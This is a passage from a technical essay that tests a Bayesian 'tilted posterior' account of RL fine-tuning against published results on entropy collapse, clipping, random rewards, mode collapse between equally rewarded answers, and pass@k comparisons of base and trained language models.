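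The upper limit affects rare tokens far more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08. In the paper's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some problems were nearly identical. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher, kept entropy higher and made the samples more varied. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let rare tokens fall to almost zero probability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that Clip-Higher reduced the collapse compared with plain GRPO, as did an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy near a target.

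Jin and colleagues varied such settings one at a time, keeping the model, problems and verifier the same. The table shows the entropy at the end of training and the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Setting | Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.366 | 20.4% |
| Standard limits (0.8 and 1.2) | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% |
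| Standard limits | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| Standard limits | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower limit loosened to 0.72 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower limit tightened to 0.88 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 4 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| No tokens with negative advantage | 4 | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| No tokens with positive advantage | 4 | 0.884 | 42.7% |

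Final entropy varies by a factor of 60, while accuracy stays within about three percentage points. The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropy figures from its last step, so the pairs do not match exactly. Even so, no single curve like that of Cui and colleagues fits these pairs. With the adaptive bonus, the model reached slightly higher accuracy than with plain GRPO and kept most of its entropy.

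The tilted posterior depends only on the base model, the reward and beta. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 changes none of these, yet final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.539. If training reached the posterior, the clipping limit might affect how quickly it did so, but it would not change the final entropy.

Stopping at different points on the path of tilted posteriors could explain only some of the differences between these runs. It fits the second to fourth rows of the table, since more updates per batch also means more updates in total. But Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster with Clip-Higher. Going further along a single path cannot produce both results for the same model and problems.

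Another possible reply is that, without a KL penalty, all fully correct policies are equally optimal, so conditioning could not be used to predict which of them these runs would reach. This is correct about the optimum, but it means that the base model and the verifier do not determine how varied the trained model will be. Predicting its diversity also requires knowing the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch.

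Cui and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. Conditioning predicts the effect on entropy, but in the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues, larger penalties reduced diversity. The loss of accuracy should be small at the exact optimum, because even a coefficient of 0.1 divides the odds of a wrong answer by about 22,000. Unless the coefficients were much larger than that, the penalised policies probably did not reach their tilted posteriors.

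Clipping makes the collapse faster or slower, but it isn't the original cause. Entropy fell by two-thirds even with one update per batch, when clipping never applies. In that case the policy being updated is the same one that generated the responses, so every probability ratio is 1.

### Positive advantages and training data

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantage are the main cause of the collapse. Raising the probability of a sampled token takes probability from the other tokens, and this usually lowers entropy because sampled tokens tend to be likely already. Penalising a sampled token has the opposite effect. The last two rows of the table support this, and Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained on only correct or only incorrect responses.

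Yet the reward alone cannot explain the contrast. For a single prompt and fresh samples from the current policy, the average update from rewarding only correct responses points in the same direction as the average update from penalising only wrong ones. Rewarding correct responses by 1 is the same as penalising wrong ones by 1 and then adding 1 to every response's weight, and adding a constant to every weight does not change the average policy gradient. The large difference in the experiment must therefore come from departures from these ideal conditions, such as small groups of samples, repeated use of the same batch, clipping, or the different weight that each method gives to easy and hard problems, none of which appears in the formula for the posterior.

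Changing the update for very few tokens can also have a large effect on entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. Their method, Clip-Cov, leaves about 0.02% of tokens out of the update, choosing them at random from those with high covariance. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, Clip-Cov raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.209. Leaving out an equal share of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantage raised it only to 0.058, so covariance helps identify the tokens that most affect entropy. Accuracy was practically the same with both methods.

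Direct entropy bonuses are harder to use. Cui and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 or less had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve accuracy over other baselines. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead gives tokens a larger advantage if the model was uncertain when it wrote them. When Jin and colleagues tried this, entropy ended at 0.017, no higher than with plain GRPO. Hao and colleagues explain that updates on uncertain tokens change entropy the most, so giving these tokens more weight makes entropy fall faster once it has started to fall.

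The choice of training problems also matters. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy with one update per batch fell from 0.118 to between 0.02 and 0.03. If each prompt had its own posterior, the other prompts would be irrelevant. But a smaller dataset may also mean that the model sees each problem many more times, which would take it further along the path for that problem. A cleaner comparison varies how similar the problems are while keeping their number fixed. With 2,538 problems, entropy was 0.087 when they came from a few clusters of similar problems and 0.104 when they were chosen at random. With 5,031 problems, the random set had the lower entropy. The effect of data diversity is therefore much less certain than that of clipping.

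### Token entropy and the variety of solutions

Policy entropy is averaged over tokens, so it can be a poor guide to how many different solutions a model writes. Suppose a model chooses between four methods with equal probability in its first token and then writes a fixed 500-token solution for that method. The entropy of its solutions is log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is less than 0.003 nats per token. By the usual measure, this model has collapsed more completely than any in the table, although it still uses four methods. Conversely, a model that varied only its wording could have high entropy per token.

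*Reasoning with Exploration* finds that entropy is highest at words that connect or direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". At some of these words the model may be choosing between approaches, which affects the course of the solution more than choosing between synonyms such as "because" and "since", as it may be doing at others.

Jin and colleagues used entropy bonuses and penalties to vary the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variety of word sequences in the models' answers to competition problems rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama. So a fall in token entropy makes a model repeat its wording. But counting distinct word sequences, like measuring token entropy, doesn't show whether two differently worded solutions use the same idea.

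High entropy can also be a sign of bad text. *DAPO* reports that one way of averaging the training loss failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long responses, and that entropy rose as a result. When Jin and colleagues trained the Llama model without any positive advantages, its entropy ended at 2.18 nats and its average accuracy in mathematics was 17.1%, compared with 0.04 nats and 21.4% under plain GRPO.

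A full test of the Bayesian account would sort a model's correct solutions by method and compare the proportions before and after training. Token entropy cannot replace that comparison, but it is still evidence. The verifier ignores both method and wording, so the filtered model would keep the base model's variety in both. A model that still used every method but always wrote each one in the same words would have lost variety that the reward gave it no reason to lose. Restoring entropy does not by itself reverse such a loss. With Clip-Higher, the model ended at 0.539 nats per token, well above its initial 0.366, but a model can reach that figure without recovering the base model's proportions among correct solutions.

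## Collapse when the reward gives no reason to choose

Correct solutions to mathematics problems are hard to sort by method, but answers are easy to sort when a prompt has only two correct ones. If both earn the same reward, conditioning keeps their relative odds the same as in the base model, so any shift must have another cause. A reward decided by coin flip is an even cleaner test because it contains no evidence, so conditioning on it changes nothing. Experiments of both kinds have found large changes.

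### One or two

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to write its answer between specified tags. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They ran ordinary KL-penalised training for about 500 steps, with several random seeds and KL coefficients from 0.001 upwards. Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was the likelier answer under the base model.

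How far this departs from conditioning depends on the base model's odds, which the paper does not state. If 80% of the base model's valid answers were 1s, the filtered model would keep that share and have an entropy of 0.50 nats, so a policy that never wrote 2 would clearly have lost variety without cause. But if the share was 99.9%, the filtered model would write 2 once in a thousand answers, and a run that matched it exactly would look like a collapse.

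The few runs that did not end on 1 are better evidence, because they presumably ended on 2, the rarer of the two equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues hold the objective responsible for collapse, but it cannot explain a run that ends on the rarer answer. The tilted posterior also doesn't depend on the random seed.

### A bonus for the rarer answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the target itself is diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the rewards of bad outputs alone. Among the good outputs in a batch, it finds the one that the base model considers most probable, called the anchor z. Every good output y then receives the reward

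r′(y) = r(z) + beta · (log b(z) − log b(y)).

The second term is a bonus that grows as the output becomes rarer under the base model. In the tilted posterior, it cancels the differences in base probability among good outputs, since b(y) · exp(r′(y)/beta) equals b(z) · exp(r(z)/beta) for every good output. In the earlier example, the base model gave the correct answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At beta = 0.1, their rewards become 1, 1.07 and 1.18, and the target gives all three the same probability.

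In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often while keeping the correct format. Across checkpoints, they were correct as often as the ordinary runs, and their answers were more varied.

The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, treating the highest-scoring responses in each batch as good. With MARA, the model gave an average of 4.1 distinct responses out of ten to a creative prompt, compared with 3.9 for the same kind of algorithm without it, a difference within the margin of error. The model trained with MARA scored higher on a second reward model, but a measure of semantic diversity did not improve. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring ones, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm.

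MARA is designed to produce more variety than conditioning would preserve, so it does not restore the base model's proportions even when it works. Its even split can also be a poor target for long texts. With beta = 0.1, a correct solution that is 100 nats less probable than the anchor gets a bonus of 10, ten times the reward for being correct. If the verifier checks only the final answer, this bonus could favour strange or needlessly long solutions that end correctly.

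### Why the likelier answer gains

With a separate logit for each output, the ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, 1 − m, where m is the policy's mean reward. Their log-odds are the difference between their logits, so for each unit of learning rate the log-odds of A over B change by

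(p_A − p_B) · (1 − m).

This rate is positive whenever A is more probable than B and the policy still makes mistakes. Each sample of either answer earns the same reward, but the model samples A more often, so A is reinforced more. If A has probability 0.30, B has probability 0.15, and the mean reward is 0.5, the rate is 0.075. Under the natural policy gradient, which drops the factor p from the update, both logits rise by the same amount, so the rate is zero.

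The drift slows as mistakes disappear, but by then it has changed the proportions a good deal. If the policy in the example follows the exact gradient until 99% of its answers are correct, A makes up about 88% of the correct answers, B about 10% and C about 2%. In the filtered model, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes such collapse to the objective, but the update rule must also contribute, because the natural gradient maximises the same expected reward without favouring the more likely answer. In their slides for the paper, Sinha, Elango and Liu present a remedy that scales each outcome's reward by 1/p, where p is the outcome's probability. This cancels the factor p in the reward term. The baseline term still contains p, so it pushes down common answers more than rare ones until all correct answers are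 equally likely.

A language model chooses one token at a time, so the drift formula applies separately at each token, with m as the mean reward from that point onwards. In the 1-or-2 task, the important choice comes at the answer token. The drift there depends on how often the model still makes mistakes at that token or later, not on earlier formatting mistakes. If these later mistakes are rare, the drift is too weak to explain the whole collapse.

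### Sampling noise and a weak pull back

Noise can produce a collapse even without drift. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. If a batch contains unusually many 2s alongside some wrong answers, the update makes 2 more probable, and the next batch will probably contain more 2s. These chance shifts can add up until one answer is so rare that training never samples it and so never rewards it. The answer that starts out more probable is more likely to survive, but noise can eliminate either one, which would explain why a few runs ended on 2. The natural gradient does not remove this noise.

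The KL penalty works against both effects, but only weakly when beta is small. Suppose the policy gives almost nothing but two correct answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their log-odds have moved d nats away from the base model's. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the penalty moves the log-odds back at a rate of

2 · beta · p(1 − p) · d.

For p = 0.9, d = 1 and beta = 0.001, this is 0.00018. The drift at the same probabilities is 0.8 times the error rate, so it stays stronger than the penalty until the model makes fewer than about one mistake in 4,400 answers. Even after that, the return may be too slow to matter within a few hundred steps.

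MARA may work partly because it moves the target to an even split, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest. The pull is strongest there and the drift is zero. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, would also magnify MARA's bonus. If the base odds are 9 to 1 and beta is 0.001, the rarer answer's reward is only 0.0022 higher than the common one's. But in a group of correct answers, this is the only difference in reward, so GRPO's rescaling of advantages gives it as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers in other groups.

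### An earlier argument about the update rule

Researchers had blamed the update rule for mode collapse before these experiments. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023), a LessWrong post, describes a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The algorithm compares each reward with a running estimate of the expected reward, which starts at 0.

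When the model writes "wedding", the reward is above the estimate, so the word's logit rises by 1 and the estimate moves to 1. When it then writes "party", the reward is below the estimate, so that word's logit drops by 0.5 and the estimate moves to 0.5. The reward for "wedding" is now above the estimate again, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. The probability of "wedding" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88, and approaches 1.

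If both words earned a reward of 1, the cycle would stop after one update, because the estimate would equal both rewards. The word the model happened to write first would keep an advantage of one logit, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The mechanism therefore cannot cause a full collapse between equally rewarded answers, but a single chance sample can shift their odds.

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn suggest instead comparing each word's reward with a prediction for that word. Once the prediction is accurate, the word gets no further reinforcement. In their simple example, each word's logit rises by its reward, so the final policy is proportional to b(y) · exp(r(y)). This is the tilted posterior at beta = 1, which the modified rule reaches without a KL penalty.

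They tested the modified rule on a very small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The modified rule produced mixed strategies, but these varied between trials and seemed to drift slowly towards choosing both moves equally often, regardless of their rewards. In a note to the post, TurnTrout wrote that later evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

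Some replies defended collapse. One commenter argued that a system should choose the best option nearly every time once it knows which one that is, and blamed a fixed learning rate and poor exploration rather than the definition of the advantage. TurnTrout answered that the modified rule converges even with a fixed learning rate. Another commenter pointed out that everyone wants total collapse if the options are saving a life and committing murder. These are good objections when one option is better, but they do not justify collapse between 1 and 2.

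### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using several kinds of 0/1 reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows how much each reward improved this score.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
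| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A random reward has the same expected value for every response. Tilting therefore multiplies all probabilities by the same factor, so the posterior equals the base model at any beta. The drift formula also predicts no change, because every response has an expected advantage of zero.

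Yet training on random rewards changed how the model solved problems. The share of its responses containing Python code rose from 65% to 95.6%, although the model could not run the code and had to guess the output. Its methods became less varied, even though the rewards gave no evidence against solving problems in plain language.

The shift to code helps explain the higher score. Before training, 60.9% of the responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. If these rates had stayed the same, the increase in the share of responses with code would alone have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with a sentence stating that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points.

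The probability of a reward made little difference to the final gain, as long as it was above zero. Shao and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time, though at different speeds. With a probability of 0, every response had the same reward, so the model learned nothing and its score did not change. If each of the four other runs had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved only one time in sixteen. This suggests a systematic bias, but four runs are too few to prove one.

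Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained on random rewards. Several of them never wrote code. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of the rest. Strengthening a habit such as writing code raises a model's score only if the habit leads to correct answers, so a flat or falling score does not show that the model stayed the same. Testing the Bayesian prediction in these models would require measuring how their responses changed as well as how many were correct.

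### Clipping or chance?

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. Random increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out, but the upper clipping limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Common tokens can therefore keep more of their increases, which would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code, and the other two were to change the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update. None of these runs showed the same reliable rise in code use and accuracy, but runs without clipping were unstable, and some with other random seeds also reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, but presented clipping as the explanation in the February 2026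 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large in absolute size as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model cannot be learning from clipping.

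The calculation isn't decisive, because it compares the sizes of the two effects rather than their averages. The ordinary signal from random rewards varies in direction and tends to cancel out, while even a small bias adds up if its direction stays the same. After about 300 independent responses, a constant bias one seventeenth the size of the ordinary signal would match the accumulated noise. The contradictory runs are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation, but results without clipping vary so much between seeds in both studies that neither settles how clipping affects accuracy.

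The effect on entropy was more consistent. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The reward contained no information in any of these runs, so clipping determined whether the policy became more or less varied. The covariance rule predicts no change in either case, because random advantages are uncorrelated with a response's probability, but the rule is only a first-order approximation and leaves out clipping.

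Chen and colleagues also calculated how noise affects entropy without clipping. For a choice between two options, random updates reduce entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and increase it if the probability is higher. This is because near an even split, a shift in the log-odds in either direction reduces entropy. When one option dominates, a shift towards it removes less entropy than a shift away from it adds. The initial split of 65% code and 35% plain language, treated as a single choice, falls in the range where noise reduces entropy.

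### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Some researchers suspect that the higher scores come from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On a benchmark that the models had not already seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, which were too recent for the model to have seen, rewards other than ground truth changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

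Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They trained a Llama model that had already been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although its training data may also have included the problems. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. It does not show that a gain is possible without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the stronger model were contaminated.

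They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct. They define damage as the advantage that correct responses lose because the rewards are random. For n correct responses in a group of G, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which is all the advantage that correct responses would have had with accurate rewards. On average, random rewards therefore give correct responses no advantage, whether the model is strong or weak. The argument can explain why training is steadier when nearly all responses are correct, but not why accuracy goes up.

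The starting scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report scores for untrained models that are too low compared with official or standardised results, which would make any later gain look larger. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its initial score considerably.

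These disputes about why accuracy rose matter less for the Bayesian account, because random rewards are no more evidence for a memorised answer than for a solution in Python. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depends on both the model and the prompt. Two checkpoints of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical responses with random rewards. In another test, which used random tokens as prompts, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so training on random rewards can affect models outside the Qwen family too.

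## Base models that overtake their trained versions when given many attempts

Reinforcement learning usually raises the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt. But when the base and trained models each get hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model often catches up and sometimes solves more. Exact conditioning on correctness cannot produce this result on the training problems, because it makes a correct answer more likely on every one of them.

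### Pass@k under conditioning

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, and calculating the fraction of possible sets of k answers that contain a correct one.

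With 0/1 rewards, the tilted posterior multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/beta), so the chance of success becomes

p · exp(1/beta) / (p · exp(1/beta) + 1 − p).

At beta = 0.5, the tilted posterior raises a 0.05 chance of success to 0.28, which lifts pass@8 from 0.34 to 0.93. The chance rises at every beta, as long as the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Pass@k increases with the chance of success, so it rises too, for every k. If a trained policy's average pass@k falls below the base model's on some set of prompts, the policy has become less likely to succeed on at least one of them, so it cannot be the tilted posterior for that prompt.

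Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a policy that collapses onto A has a pass@k of 1 for every k. For pass@k to fall, a policy must concentrate on wrong answers to some prompts. A sharp target cannot explain this concentration in RLVR, because lowering beta only makes correct answers more likely.

The test is limited because the tilted posterior is defined only for the training prompts, while most studies measure pass@k on new ones. The guarantee also holds only at a sampling temperature of 1, but researchers often use 0.6, which changes both models' distributions token by token.

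### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. They used six benchmarks, allowing up to 128 attempts per problem on some and 1,024 on others. They also tested models trained for programming and visual mathematics, which started from instruction-tuned models.

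The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two models trained with stronger recipes began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind. Results on the programming and visual tasks were similar.

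Two prompts are enough to produce such a crossing. Suppose the base model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.05, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. Training raises average pass@1 from 0.175 to 0.5, but the trained model gains nothing from further attempts. The base model overtakes it at the fifth attempt, and its average pass@64 is 0.98, compared with 0.5 for the trained model. The tilted posterior at beta = 0.5 would solve the first problem with probability 0.76 and the second with probability 0.28. Its average pass@1 would be 0.52, about the same as the trained model's, but its pass@64 would be almost 1.

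Yue and colleagues found a similar split in real models. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and more had rates of exactly 0, while fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of current RLVR models "remains bounded" by the base model. This bound is a practical one, based on their finding that a few hundred attempts are often enough for the base model to write a correct solution. With unlimited samples, any language model would eventually write every correct solution because it gives every text some probability, and so would a program that picked tokens at random.

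### A decline on the training problems

A smaller experiment by Yue and colleagues provides the best evidence against exact conditioning because it includes the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, and kept 821 similar problems for testing.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
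|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 on the training problems fell by 2.9 points, or about 58 problems. The loss is small compared with the large gain in pass@1, but it grew at every checkpoint, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain it. The trained model's pass@1 was also far from that of the filtered model. The filtered model always answers correctly when the base model can, so its pass@1 on these problems would be at least 67%.

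The fall in pass@256 must come from the way training updates the network, or from a trade-off between problems that share its parameters. The lack of a KL penalty does not explain it, because getting worse at a training problem lowers the expected reward on that problem.

Small groups of samples may contribute to this reversal. Under GRPO, a group in which every response is wrong gives no training signal. With eight responses per group, as in this experiment, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gives no signal in 66% of groups, while updates from easier problems keep changing the network. With 32 responses the figure drops to 19%, and Yue and colleagues found a higher pass@128 with groups of 32. But they could train that model for only 220 steps, so shorter training may explain some of the improvement.

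Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The optimal policy under the penalised objective cannot do worse than the base model on any training problem, so the trained policy was probably far from optimal. The summarisation policies that Kirk and colleagues trained with higher KL coefficients also seem to have been far from optimal.

Lower entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Flattening the next-token distributions therefore did not recover all the solutions that had become rare.

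Not every trained model falls behind. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms in the experiment, had a pass@256 of 67.7% on the training problems and 69.7% on the new ones, slightly above the base model in both cases. On MATH-500, all six algorithms were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256, though GRPO fell behind with longer training. Yue and colleagues' claim that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones is therefore a little too strong for their own data.

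### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of them at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. A base model with more varied wrong answers is more likely to hit the right answer by luck than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

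To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the base model also overtook the trained model there when given many attempts. These checks show that luck does not fully explain the base model's results, but the AIME sample is very small.

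*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe, using an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up as before when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. The advantage was less visible on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the judgements by hand but acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

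This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can properly solve, but it gives less support to the Bayesian account. The verifier rewarded correct answers regardless of the reasoning, so conditioning on correctness would have made lucky answers more common along with soundly reasoned ones, and ordinary pass@k would have risen on the training problems.

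The same study contains evidence of a more welcome departure from conditioning. Suppose the base model reasons soundly in 10% of attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. Then 18% of attempts end in the right answer, half of them by luck. Conditioning on a right answer raises the share of sound attempts from 10% to 50%, but half of the right answers are still lucky because the verifier scores both kinds the same. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, however, the share of sound reasoning among right answers kept rising on both easy and hard training problems.

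Shared parameters could explain this. Sound reasoning works on many problems, while a particular lucky guess works on only one. A policy that can change only how often it uses each strategy favours the more successful one much more strongly than the filtered model does, as in the earlier example of two strategies with different success rates.

### Longer training and newer models

Another reply is that the trained models had not trained for long enough or on varied enough tasks. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes this argument for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after such training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron*, which reports significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. In the 7-billion-parameter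 experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. That run used only mathematics and lasted 450 steps, so it does not rule out a different result from longer training on more varied tasks.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained the models with GRPO after removing overlapping problems from the training set. They also tested a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, but the trained model chooses the next token wherever the two disagree about which is most likely. For the smaller Qwen3 model, this happened at about 4% of positions.

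| Model | Version | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

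The base models caught up only at 256 attempts, and with so few problems, their final leads of 0.2 and 1.5 points are too small to count as overtaking. Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts also favours the trained model, because its responses in the smaller pair were about twice as long as the base model's.

The hybrid did better than the base model at every k, as conditioning predicts, although its lead over the smaller base model at k = 256 could be due to chance. Its 6.1-point lead over the smaller trained model at k = 256 is statistically significant. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole response, with the mix set to match the hybrid's pass@1, gave a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The better choices a model learns through reinforcement learning can therefore be separated from at least some of the narrowing that comes with them. Zhang and colleagues offer the hybrid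 as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical method because it has to run both models for every token.

Yue, Wen, Zhang and their colleagues compared only open models, and those whose size is stated have at most 32 billion parameters. The comparison requires access to both the base and trained models, which outside researchers seldom have for the leading commercial systems. The results may not carry over to those systems.

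### Sharpening without a reward

A rival to the Bayesian account holds that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model, making its likely outputs likelier still. If so, it should be possible to get the same benefit without any training or reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by sampling from a power distribution, in which the probability of a whole text y is proportional to

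b(y)^γ,

where b(y) is its probability under the base model and γ is greater than 1. They mainly used γ = 4, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into 81 to 1. Typicality bias sharpens the tilted posterior in the same way, and a reward of log b(y) alone, at beta = 1/3, would give exactly this distribution.

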